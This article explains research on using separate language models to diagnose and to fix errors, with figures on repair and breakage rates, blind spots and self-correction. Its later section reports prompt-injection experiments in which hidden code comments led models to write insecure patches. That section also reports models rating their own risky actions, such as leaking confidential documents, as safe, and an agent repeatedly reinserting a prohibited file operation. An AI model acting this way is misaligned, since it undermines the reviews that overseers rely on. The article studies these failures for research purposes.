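# Using different AI models to diagnose a flaw and to fix it

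## What does it mean to split diagnosis from remedy?

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make mistakes. One common way to reduce them is a loop of criticism and revision with three roles. A writer produces the first version, which may be an answer, a program or a plan. A critic checks whether and where it is wrong, and a fixer revises it. Papers also call the writer a generator, solver, actor or executor, the critic a reviewer, and the fixer a refiner or repair model. One model can play all three roles, or a developer can assign them to different models, so that one finds the flaw and another fixes it.

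At first, one model did both the diagnosis and the fix. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had a model criticise its own harmful answers against a written principle and then revise them within a single conversation. *Self-Refine* (Madaan and colleagues, 2023) had a model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it using those comments, without any extra training.

Developers build such loops partly because people cannot check all the work models produce. Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wanted AI to help people supervise other AI, so that a small amount of careful human input could have a large effect. They said the supervising model has to keep pace with the model it supervises and stay aligned with its developers' goals.

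The loop often produces a better answer for the user. In an agent, a system that acts on a computer by itself, the critic's objection can block an action before the agent carries it out, and then there may be no fixer. The loop can also produce training data. Bai and colleagues trained their original model on its revised answers, and when the answers are used this way, a flaw that the critic misses can pass into the next model.

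### From verdict to execution

*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (Yang, Harris and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A traveller starts in the Castro, a district of San Francisco, at 9:00. Ronald is in Chinatown from 9:30 to 11:30 and needs 75 minutes. Nancy is in Nob Hill from 11:15 to 12:00 and needs 30 minutes. The writer's plan schedules Ronald for 9:30–10:30 and Nancy for 10:50–11:20.

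The verdict is that the plan fails, and the location is both entries. The explanation is that Ronald gets 60 minutes instead of 75, and that Nancy's meeting begins 25 minutes before she is free. A reasonable prescription is to stay with Ronald until 10:45 and see Nancy at 11:15. Execution means writing out the new plan with only those changes. Diagnosis is the verdict, with or without a location and an explanation, and remedy is the prescription and its execution.

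A loop can fail at any of these steps. A critic with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) detected only Ronald's short meeting, while one with 32 billion detected both faults. A fixer that followed the small critic's advice exactly would keep the traveller with Ronald until 10:45 and still schedule Nancy for 10:50. The corrected plan would earn no credit on the test the task comes from, because a plan must meet every constraint.

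A good critique does not guarantee a good revision either. Yang, Harris and colleagues read 50 cases in which a 0.6-billion-parameter fixer had made a draft worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the fixer had changed parts of the draft that were right.

Some repair loops get part of the diagnosis from a tool. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) ran each program against a set of tests, which showed whether it passed and gave an error message if it failed. A feedback model then explained the failure, and a repair model rewrote the program.

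A model can sometimes repair an error without diagnosing it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested detection and correction separately on school mathematics problems, using models that are now old. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, yet it corrected 43 of the 148 when told to check the steps and fix any errors. Li suggests that it was in effect solving the problems again. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that a model has diagnosed the flaw.

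### Who criticises and who fixes

The critic is least separate from the writer when the same model does both jobs in one conversation, as in Constitutional AI. The model then sees the work along with everything that led up to it. A developer can instead start a new session that shows the same model the work but not the conversation behind it. *Procedura* (2026) describes a system of this kind for building 3D models. The same underlying model writes the code and critiques it, but the critic runs as a separate call with its own instructions. The paper's reasoning is that a model judging its own output carries the assumptions that produced the error.

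A more distant critic is a different model from the same family, meaning one developer's line of models that share much of their data and training. Yang, Harris and colleagues combined models of six sizes from the Qwen3 family. The most distant critic comes from another family. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) sent drafts by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

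Moving to a more distant critic usually changes several things at once. A critic from another family normally starts with a fresh context, may be stronger or weaker than the writer, and may make its errors on different problems. People often hope for this last difference when they bring in a second model, but it is hard to isolate. Tanveer originally planned to test whether differences in errors predict the benefit of a second model, but found no level of difficulty at which the three available models erred comparably, and studied capability instead.

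Choosing which model fixes a flaw is a separate decision from choosing which model diagnoses it. In Tanveer's experiment, the writer received its own solution with the critique and revised it once. The critic can also make the change itself, as in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), where Claude and Codex models revised each other's programs. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that the developers of a system that runs machine-learning experiments switched to this design. They had used a reviewer that described bugs for the writer to correct, but dropped it after the writer put the same prohibited file operation back into its scripts six times.

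The revision can also go to a model that neither wrote nor criticised the draft. In one combination that Yang, Harris and colleagues tried, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the drafts, a second call to the same model criticised them, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model revised them.

### Counting repairs and breakages

Revision does two opposite things to a batch of drafts: it corrects some wrong ones and spoils some right ones. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are right before revision. Let *f* be the repair rate, the share of wrong drafts that are right afterwards, and *b* the breakage rate, the share of right drafts that are wrong afterwards. Then

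final accuracy = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The first term counts the right drafts that survive revision, and the second counts the wrong drafts that the loop repairs. Subtracting *p* gives the change in accuracy, (1 − *p*)*f* − *pb*, so revision improves accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*f* exceeds *pb*. Suppose 90 of 100 drafts are right and revision breaks 5% of those. That loses 4.5 right drafts on average, so revision must repair more than 45% of the ten wrong ones to make up for the loss. If half the drafts are right and the breakage rate is the same, repairing more than 5% of the wrong ones is enough.

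| Share of drafts right at the start (*p*) | *f* must exceed, if *b* = 0.02 | if *b* = 0.05 | if *b* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.95 | impossible |

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) already distinguished keeping right answers from repairing wrong ones, and Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, works out the condition for revision to break even. The equation holds by arithmetic for any batch of tasks scored by the same rule before and after revision. It doesn't predict results for the next batch, where the rates of keeping and repairing answers may differ. It also applies only when there is a revised answer to score. If the critic only blocks or admits work, the relevant counts are how many right pieces it blocks and how many wrong ones it admits.

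Starting accuracy can matter more than the reviser's skill. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tracked 29 open models as they revised their own answers. On yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and broke 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points because 89% of its first answers were right, and it would have needed to repair about 46% of the wrong ones to break even. On school mathematics, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B also repaired 35% of its wrong answers but broke 19% of its right ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points because only 17% of its first answers were right.

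Many older studies published only the accuracy before and after correction, which leaves both the repair rate and the breakage rate unknown. Reitich cites an early result in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 when asked to correct itself. GPT-4 could have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, fixed all nine and broken seventeen, or done anything in between.

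The repair rate itself has parts. The critic has to flag the wrong draft, the fixer has to act on the flag, and the new version has to be right. Tanveer's counts allow a split into flagging and what follows it. The writer solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems, and three critics then judged the same 100 solutions:

| Critic | Wrong drafts flagged | Flagged wrong drafts repaired | *f* | Right drafts broken | Final accuracy |
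|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context | 41 of 48 | 9 of 41 | 0.19 | 3 of 52 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 12 of 27 | 0.25 | 0 of 52 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 of 52 | 52% |

The same-model critic found more of the errors but led to fewer repairs. It also rejected 18 correct answers. The writer kept its answer in 15 of those cases and changed it to a wrong one in the other three. A writer that revised its answers more readily would have had a much higher breakage rate with this critic. These numbers are small, and the gap between 58% and 64% could be due to chance.

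Whether a fixer acts on a sound critique depends on the design of the loop as well as on the models. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs that used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, in every role. In one, a pipeline passed a reviewer's comments to a solver. In the other, three copies of the model discussed a shared draft and had to approve it unanimously. The pipeline's warnings were right 86% of the time, against 64% for the discussion. But the pipeline changed its next answer after only 34% of useful critiques, against 94% for the discussion, and it solved fewer problems overall.

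A model that changes its answer doesn't necessarily correct it. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found that when models changed an answer during debate or self-correction, the new answer was wrong in 53 to 94% of cases, depending on the model, the test and the method. Most of the models tested were of the GPT-4.1 generation or weaker.

Current models still have trouble judging whether code is correct. In an experiment in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and four Claude models, each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code, half of which were wrong. The lenient reviewers accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong code. A fixer that changes only rejected code could then repair at most 23% of the wrong code, however good the fixer is. The strict reviewers rejected 41 to 58% of the correct code, which a fixer might then break. These reviewers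 had limited information, and a reviewer that can run tests may do better.

### What a two-model loop has to beat

Beating the unrevised draft is a weak test of a revision loop, because the loop uses more computation than writing the draft did. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found that studies of self-correction often lacked strong enough baselines. Studies that use one model to diagnose flaws and another to fix them need strong baselines too.

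One fair way to judge splitting diagnosis from remedy is to compare it with spending the extra computation on a single model. Fresh attempts compete well with repair wherever tests can identify a correct one. Olausson and colleagues compared repair with drawing more programs from the same model and checking them all against the tests. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and tried one repair on each failure, it passed 1.05 times as often as with 20 fresh attempts. When it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs on each, it passed 0.97 times as often as with 22 fresh attempts.

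The choice of baseline can greatly change the size of a result. The reviewer pipeline of Yang, Jiang and colleagues solved 85.2% of its problems, against 56.8% for a single attempt by the same model. But one model that could retry after learning that its answer had failed reached 78.8%, which cuts the pipeline's advantage from 28 points to about six. Even that comparison favours the pipeline, because it used about eight times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process and that providers usually charge for). An experimenter can also test whether the critique itself helps, and not just the second pass, by letting the fixer revise without a critique, as Yang, Harris and colleagues did.

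The other fair comparison is with the stronger of the two models working alone. Reitich had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems while reading another model's worked solutions. This is not quite criticism, but it shows why the comparison matters. Mistral got 34.6% right alone and 85.2% with Llama 3.2's solutions to read. Llama 3.2 alone scored 83.8% on the same problems, so the combination beat Mistral by about 51 points but Llama by only 1.4. When Llama read Mistral's solutions, its accuracy fell to 67.4%.

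## Do models fail to find their errors or fail to fix them?

A flaw can survive a revision loop because the model missed it or because the model failed to fix it. Experimenters can distinguish the two by truthfully telling the model that its answer is wrong, or where it went wrong. Any errors that remain are then failures to fix.

### Early results, from 2023 and 2024

The first careful tests used models that are now several generations old and did not reason at length before answering. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer questions, review their answers, and then answer again using the review. On 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% (191 right answers) to 91.5% (183) after one review and to 89% after a second. Llama 2 fell from 62% to 36.5%. On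 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The wrong options often looked relevant, and the request for a review may have pushed the model towards one of them.

Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction on the same tests. Huang and colleagues found that those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so a right answer could not be changed to a wrong one. Under these conditions, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on GSM8K. Another reported gain depended on a poor first prompt. On a task that required writing text with specified words, self-correction had raised the score from 44 to 67, but the feedback prompt explained the task better than the original prompt did. With a clearer original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

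Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was right. Their figures also show some trouble with fixing errors. As Reitich points out, one GPT-4 run used the correct answers to ensure that it never revised a right answer, so its rise from 191 to 195 out of 200 means that it fixed exactly four of its nine wrong answers. The other five stayed wrong even though all nine had been correctly identified as wrong. However, nine cases are too few to estimate a rate.

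*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) measured finding and fixing errors separately. The researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle and labelled the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. In one solution, PaLM 2 was sorting four words alphabetically and dropped a word at the fourth step. The mistakes were plain enough that human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where they were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, named the right step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in only 53% of cases.

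To test repair, the researchers cut each solution at its first wrong step and had PaLM 2 write a different step and continue from there. This turned 18 to 44% of the wrong answers into right ones, depending on the puzzle. Cutting at a random step instead repaired 5 to 22%.

The paper's title makes correction sound more successful than it was. Even when PaLM 2 was given the exact location of its mistake, most of its wrong answers stayed wrong on every type of puzzle. It also received no explanation of the mistake, so the method is closer to retrying from the right place than to responding to criticism. Tyen and colleagues then simulated less accurate critics. On most types of puzzle, the repair rate exceeded the breakage rate once the critic got about 60 to 70% of the locations right. None of the five models was that accurate overall.

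Kamoi and colleagues reached a similar view of the wider literature in their 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no major study in which a model given only instructions corrected itself on general tasks under fair conditions. They counted the revisions in Constitutional AI as an unfair comparison, because the model wrote its first answers without being told to avoid harm. Self-correction worked when a tool such as a code interpreter supplied reliable feedback, or when developers had trained models for it, often on more than 100,000 examples. It also worked on tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as naming politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that models could use good feedback but had trouble producing it.

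### RefineBench and the missing checklist

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on a wider range of work. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 fields and include advanced mathematics, California bar exam questions and essay questions from South Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no criteria. Some checklists came from the institutions that set the questions. For most of the others, language models drafted criteria from a reference answer and the researchers corrected them. Experts with doctorates judged 96% of a sample of 854 criteria appropriate. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every criterion.

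Models barely improved their answers when they revised without guidance. They had up to five turns, the first to answer and the rest to revise, and could stop when they judged the answer good enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 8.1% to 7.9%. No model gained more than 2.6 points overall, although Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 on the law questions.

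Two other conditions gave the model part of the diagnosis. In the first, the model received the complete checklist after its first answer, which showed what the grader would look for but not which criteria the answer had failed or how to meet them. In the second, the model learned after each turn which criteria it had failed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no help | Fifth turn, complete checklist | Fifth turn, list of failed criteria |
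|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |

Giving each model the complete checklist raised its score by about 44 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can revise to some extent but struggle to work out what needs fixing. When the researchers revealed only half of the criteria, the models addressed those but still struggled with the rest.

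These are large effects, but a checklist contains more than a diagnosis. Criteria drafted from a reference answer can reveal part of that answer. They also show what the examiner wants, which an essay question may leave open, and a model that had the checklist from the start might have met many of the criteria in its first draft. A second model used as a critic would not normally have the checklist and would have to work out the standard from the question, just as the writer did. The 44 points are therefore closer to what a critic with the checklist could add than to what a developer should expect from an ordinary critic.

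Telling a model only whether its answer is right helps much less. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) describes a test in which five models answered four-option questions and were then told only whether they were right. This raised accuracy over ordinary self-reflection by 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) to 7.4 points (GPT-4o). Part of such a gain requires no reasoning, because a model that guesses among the other three options after a wrong answer will fix a third of its errors on average.

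Models correct their errors better when feedback is more specific. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), a model wrote text-matching patterns for 30 tasks. Showing it strings that its pattern wrongly accepted or rejected worked much better than asking it to correct itself or telling it how many hidden tests it had failed. How much of the difficulty counts as "finding" therefore depends on how much the diagnosis includes, since a model that knows only that its answer is wrong still has most of the diagnosis to do.

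### When the hint comes from the model itself

Li's experiment tested detection and correction separately, and its results seem to support the opposite conclusion. Each of three models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and then tried to correct its own wrong solutions, both unaided and with a hint about which step was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors detected | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint |
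|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 (57%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 137 of 168 (82%) | 45 of 168 (27%) | 26 of 168 (15%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 (10%) | 43 of 148 (29%) | 19 of 148 (13%) |

The most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. The proposed explanation is that strong models make few arithmetic mistakes, so their remaining errors come from misreading the problem or from bad logic, which a second look rarely fixes. This fits the error labels, which class 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's as calculation mistakes. But the models did the labelling themselves, and a model that often misses its errors may not classify them reliably.

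The paradox may also be a product of the sample. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both other models. The models also made their errors on different problems. The few that DeepSeek got wrong were presumably harder than most of those GPT-3.5 got wrong, and that alone could lower DeepSeek's correction rate. A fairer test would give all three models the same wrong solutions to correct.

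Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5's 82% detection rate could partly come from a tendency to call solutions wrong.

Li reports in the abstract that location hints hurt all three models. The counts show this for GPT-3.5 and Claude, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight. The result may not contradict Tyen and colleagues, who supplied the true location. In their experiment, random locations led to much worse corrections than true ones. Li's hints came from each model's own attempt to find the error, and many may have pointed to the wrong step. The repair methods also differed, as Tyen and colleagues removed the faulty step and everything after it, while Li left the whole wrong solution in view.

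If poor hints are the explanation, a bad diagnosis can be worse than none, and a second model is useful as a critic only if it locates errors well. But *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's solution even when they had the reference solution.

### Where unaided revision helps

Studies from 2026 show that models can improve their own answers on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found the clearest gains on SAT problems, in which a model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Right answers to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6% to 93.6%. Haiku fixed nearly three quarters of its wrong answers without changing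 any right answers to wrong ones.

The same model did badly on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. It corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by half a point. Across BBEH's subtasks, self-correction tended to help more where answers were easier to check (a correlation of 0.65, with language models rating how checkable each task was). How well a model critiques its own work can thus vary from task to task. The gains from self-correction are measured against a single first answer, and Stav and colleagues did not test whether spending the extra computation on more attempts would have done as well.

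Further rounds of revision can help, but the gains are irregular and hard to interpret. In Li's test, over up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, GPT-3.5 corrected 114 of its 168 wrong solutions, Claude 3 Haiku corrected 90 of 148, and DeepSeek corrected only six of 30. The test included only wrong solutions, so it could not show how many correct ones the same rounds would have broken. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* found almost no new information after the first revision in runs of up to five passes, including runs that used more than one model.

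Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) report one of the largest recent gains in *Refining Over Resampling*. They had small models write eight solutions to each mathematics problem, put every solution through four rounds of critique and correction, and took a majority vote. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% on MATH500, a standard test, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight unrevised solutions. On a set of competition problems, the same model's score rose from 25% with two rounds to 27.5% with three and 32.5% with four, then fell to 27.5% with five.

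This comparison equalises the number of solutions but not the computation. Each round needs three model calls per solution, so the full method makes 104 calls and the plain vote makes eight. The critique added only about two points. When Bilal and colleagues removed it and let the corrector work from the solution alone, the model still scored 55.6% on MATH500, so most of the improvement came from reworking the solutions.

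Some apparent corrections are artifacts of scoring. A scoring program must extract the final answer from a model's text. If the first reply runs out of space before stating an answer and the revision states one, the program records a repair even though the reasoning may not have changed. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these cases from those where the program could read both answers. In five tests of two large models, Hy3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, revision changed accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but the net change among cases with two readable answers was zero in every test.

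The same problem can make revision look harmful when the revised reply is the one cut off. Chen and colleagues reversed the apparent effect of self-correction on the same model and task just by changing the prompts so that fewer answers were cut off. Both the old negative results and the new positive ones could contain such errors. A doubling of accuracy in a 1.5-billion-parameter model is one result worth checking for them.

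### Models that check themselves while solving

Reasoning models often reach a candidate answer partway through their written working and then go on checking it. If this checking worked well, a separate critic would have less to add. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied the working of eight open reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked every candidate answer and examined what followed. More than 90% of the later passages confirmed the existing answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Checking after the first candidate raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points, although it used 17 to 48% of the tokens.

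That count begins at the first candidate answer, so it leaves out any error a model catches before then. Kang and colleagues' training results suggest another benefit of checking. Models trained on examples with more checking scored about four points higher, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first full solution in a model's working with the later ones, excluding cases where both were right. On a 2025 mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B's later solutions corrected a wrong first solution in 7.1% of the remaining cases and replaced a right one with a wrong one in 13.0%. This is a net loss, whereas Kang and colleagues found a small net gain, so the overall effect is unsettled. Both teams found that later solutions rarely corrected a wrong first one.

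One possible reason is that the model starts reasoning from a preference it never really tests. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model gave an immediate answer to a question and then answered it again with full reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, the full reasoning often ended at the same wrong answer.

Explicitly asking models to revise their answers has not changed this much. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became about 70% shorter after the first turn, and in later turns it mostly confirmed that its answer was consistent. Stav and colleagues found small gains for Google's strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 97% to 100% on SAT problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only from 34.2% to 35.4%, because it corrected about 16% of its wrong answers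 but replaced 27% of its right answers with wrong ones.

Zhang notes that reasoning models already answer most questions correctly on easier tests, so they have little to gain from revision. The models in these studies are older than the best ones of late 2026, but some current models still have trouble finding errors. In the code experiment that included GPT-6 Astra, the lenient reviewers accepted most of the wrong code.

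### What a new critic can change

The value of a new critic depends on which step is failing. If the fixer changes only flagged drafts, the repair rate is the share of wrong drafts that the critic flags, *d*, times the share of those that the fixer repairs, *r*:

*f* = *d* × *r*

A critic that gives only a verdict can raise *d*, but even if it flags every wrong draft, *f* cannot exceed the share that the fixer can repair.

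In Li's experiment, Claude 3 Haiku's repairs were limited mainly by its ability to find errors. A loop that revised only the solutions Haiku flagged could repair at most 15, whereas Haiku corrected 43 when asked to check them all. A critic that flagged every wrong solution could therefore have nearly tripled the repairs, with Haiku still doing the fixing.

In Tanveer's olympiad experiment, failure to fix errors limited the results more than failure to find them. The same-model critic flagged 41 of the 48 wrong drafts, but the writer repaired only nine. If the critic had flagged all 48 and the writer had repaired the same share, the number of repairs would have risen only to about ten or eleven.

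A critic that supplies more than a verdict can also raise *r*. Giving PaLM 2 the true locations of its errors did this, as did giving the pattern-writing model specific failing examples. As *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a model's own feedback cannot identify information that the model lacks, but a critic that has the information can pass it on. Even so, a fixer may resist correct feedback or lack the skill to act on it. A new critic can also lower the breakage rate by leaving correct drafts alone, which helps even if no additional errors are repaired.

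Before adding a second model, a developer can measure how much a better critic could help by giving the fixer correct diagnoses of drafts known to be wrong and counting the repairs. If the fixer repairs many more drafts than it does in the existing loop, a better critic could help. If it still repairs few, changing the critic will not raise the repair rate much. Even when the critic is the weak part, its replacement need not be a different model, since *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in which models fail to correct errors in their own output but correct the same errors when they come from elsewhere.

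## Is a fresh context enough, or must the critic be another model?

A model may miss an error in its own work because it lacks the knowledge to see it, or because of how the conversation presents the work. If the model lacks the knowledge, the critic has to be a different model or have another source of information. If the presentation is the problem, a new session with the same model may be enough.

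Chat systems pass a conversation to the model as one long text. A format called a chat template labels each passage as coming from the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool. An experimenter can therefore put the same words under a different label and see whether the model's response changes.

### The same error under a different label

Ken Tsui, who created *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in two places. In one condition the error stood in the assistant's reply, and the model continued from there as if it had written the error itself. In the other it stood in the user's message, and the model began a new reply. The simplest test asked for 1 + 1 and supplied the answer 3. Harder ones used school mathematics solutions with planted errors, and wrong solutions that language models had really produced. Tsui measured the gap between the two conditions as

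blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that reaches the right answer 20% of the time in the first condition and 80% in the second has a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the average was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

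The models corrected the same errors when a user appeared to have made them, so missing knowledge cannot explain this gap. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty reply gave the models no new information about the problem, yet it reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. On the school mathematics problems, it raised accuracy from 18% to 80%, close to the 88% that the models reached when the error was in the user's message.

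Tsui also changed the label's effect by editing the model's internal activity. He took the average difference in that activity between the two conditions and subtracted it while the model processed an error in its own reply. Llama-3.1-8B then correctly answered 26% of the school mathematics problems instead of 2%, while a random change of the same size made no difference.

The blind spot probably comes from training data. Common collections of example conversations contain almost no cases of the assistant correcting its own mistakes, while examples generated by reasoning models contain many. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models themselves had little or no blind spot.

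These results are weaker evidence about critics than the 64.5% suggests. Nobody asked the models to check anything, so the test measured spontaneous correction, whereas a critic is explicitly asked to check. Most of the errors also came from outside the model. When Tsui tested three small models on errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, moving the errors to the user's message led to corrections in only 4.3 to 10.8% of cases. The models therefore knew enough to correct at least that share of the errors.

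### Naming an error without reaching a better answer

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's written reasoning. They selected tasks in which the model carried on without correcting the claim, then told the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions the model also received an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. They tested nine models on arithmetic and logic problems, in 12 combinations, most with 30 tasks each.

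The researchers counted an explicit correction only if the model named the wrong claim and rejected it. In ten of the 12 combinations, at least one outside label significantly increased explicit corrections, and the best label added between 23 and 93 percentage points. Nine of these combinations stayed significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. For Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic, the copy labelled as memory added 53 points, while a second copy inside the model's own reasoning added about 7, so repetition does not explain the increase.

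The final answers did not improve in the same way:

| Model | Where the wrong claim appeared | Named and rejected it | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Own reasoning only | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Also in a user's message | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Also in memory | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Own reasoning only | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Also in a user's message | 60.0% | 80.0% |
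| Llama-3.3-70B | Also in memory | 86.7% | 56.7% |

None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant, although with 30 tasks a real change of ten points could easily go unnoticed. The models had often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one. Relabelling therefore made them name more errors but did not measurably raise their accuracy.

Silent recalculation may be good enough for a model working alone, but it doesn't help a separate fixer, which needs the critic's description of what is wrong. The experiment doesn't test the hardest part of a real critic's job, which is finding the claim, because the researchers chose which claim to copy.

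Models that already named most errors when told to audit their reasoning gained little from relabelling. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B named 77% of errors without relabelling, and DeepSeek-R1 named all of them in a small extra test. Current reasoning models may therefore gain less from relabelling, though Qwen3-30B gained 30 points with reasoning switched on.

A further test by Chen and colleagues shows that the wording of the request also matters. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it was labeled as coming from outside that reasoning. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat its memory as true and not to verify it raised the second rate to 70%. Telling a critic that a draft is correct could presumably undo much of the benefit of a fresh context.

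### Rating an action the model has just taken

Coding agents often review their own changes before anyone accepts them. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Self-Attribution Bias* with ten models, including GPT-5 and several Claude models. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In the tests, a model wrote a patch (a proposed change to a program) and then rated it in the same reply, in its next reply, or in a new session that showed the patch in a user's message.

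The researchers used the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patch that passes its tests has a higher rating than a randomly chosen patch that fails, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new session, 0.92 in the next reply and 0.89 in the same reply. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for failing patches, the ones a critic is supposed to stop. Another model could hardly have ranked the patches better than GPT-5 did in a new session. The 0.99 may depend on the task, since the reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions* did far worse at telling right code from wrong. Even with a good ranking, the developer still has to choose the rating below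 which the system rejects a patch.

The bias also affected judgements of safety. Khullar and colleagues hid instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure patches, then asked the same models whether to approve them. In one setting, models were five times more likely to approve a patch when it appeared as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new session, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

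The effect was much weaker when models judged another model's work. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's patches had an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as Claude's own. A developer who tests a reviewer only on stored examples from other sources could therefore miss the problem. However, models also underrated the risk of some computer actions that the researchers had prepared in advance.

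Khullar and colleagues consider the failures in their experiments relatively easy to avoid by copying the action and the record of what led to it into a new context, which does not require a second model. However, their tasks were short, and they did not test long sessions in which an agent makes many decisions before the review.

### Does the critic need to know who wrote the work?

Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure patches in new sessions and varied only what the prompt said about authorship. It attributed the patch to the model itself, attributed it to another model, or named no author. Each model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point across these conditions on a ten-point scale. Large shifts appeared only when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn.

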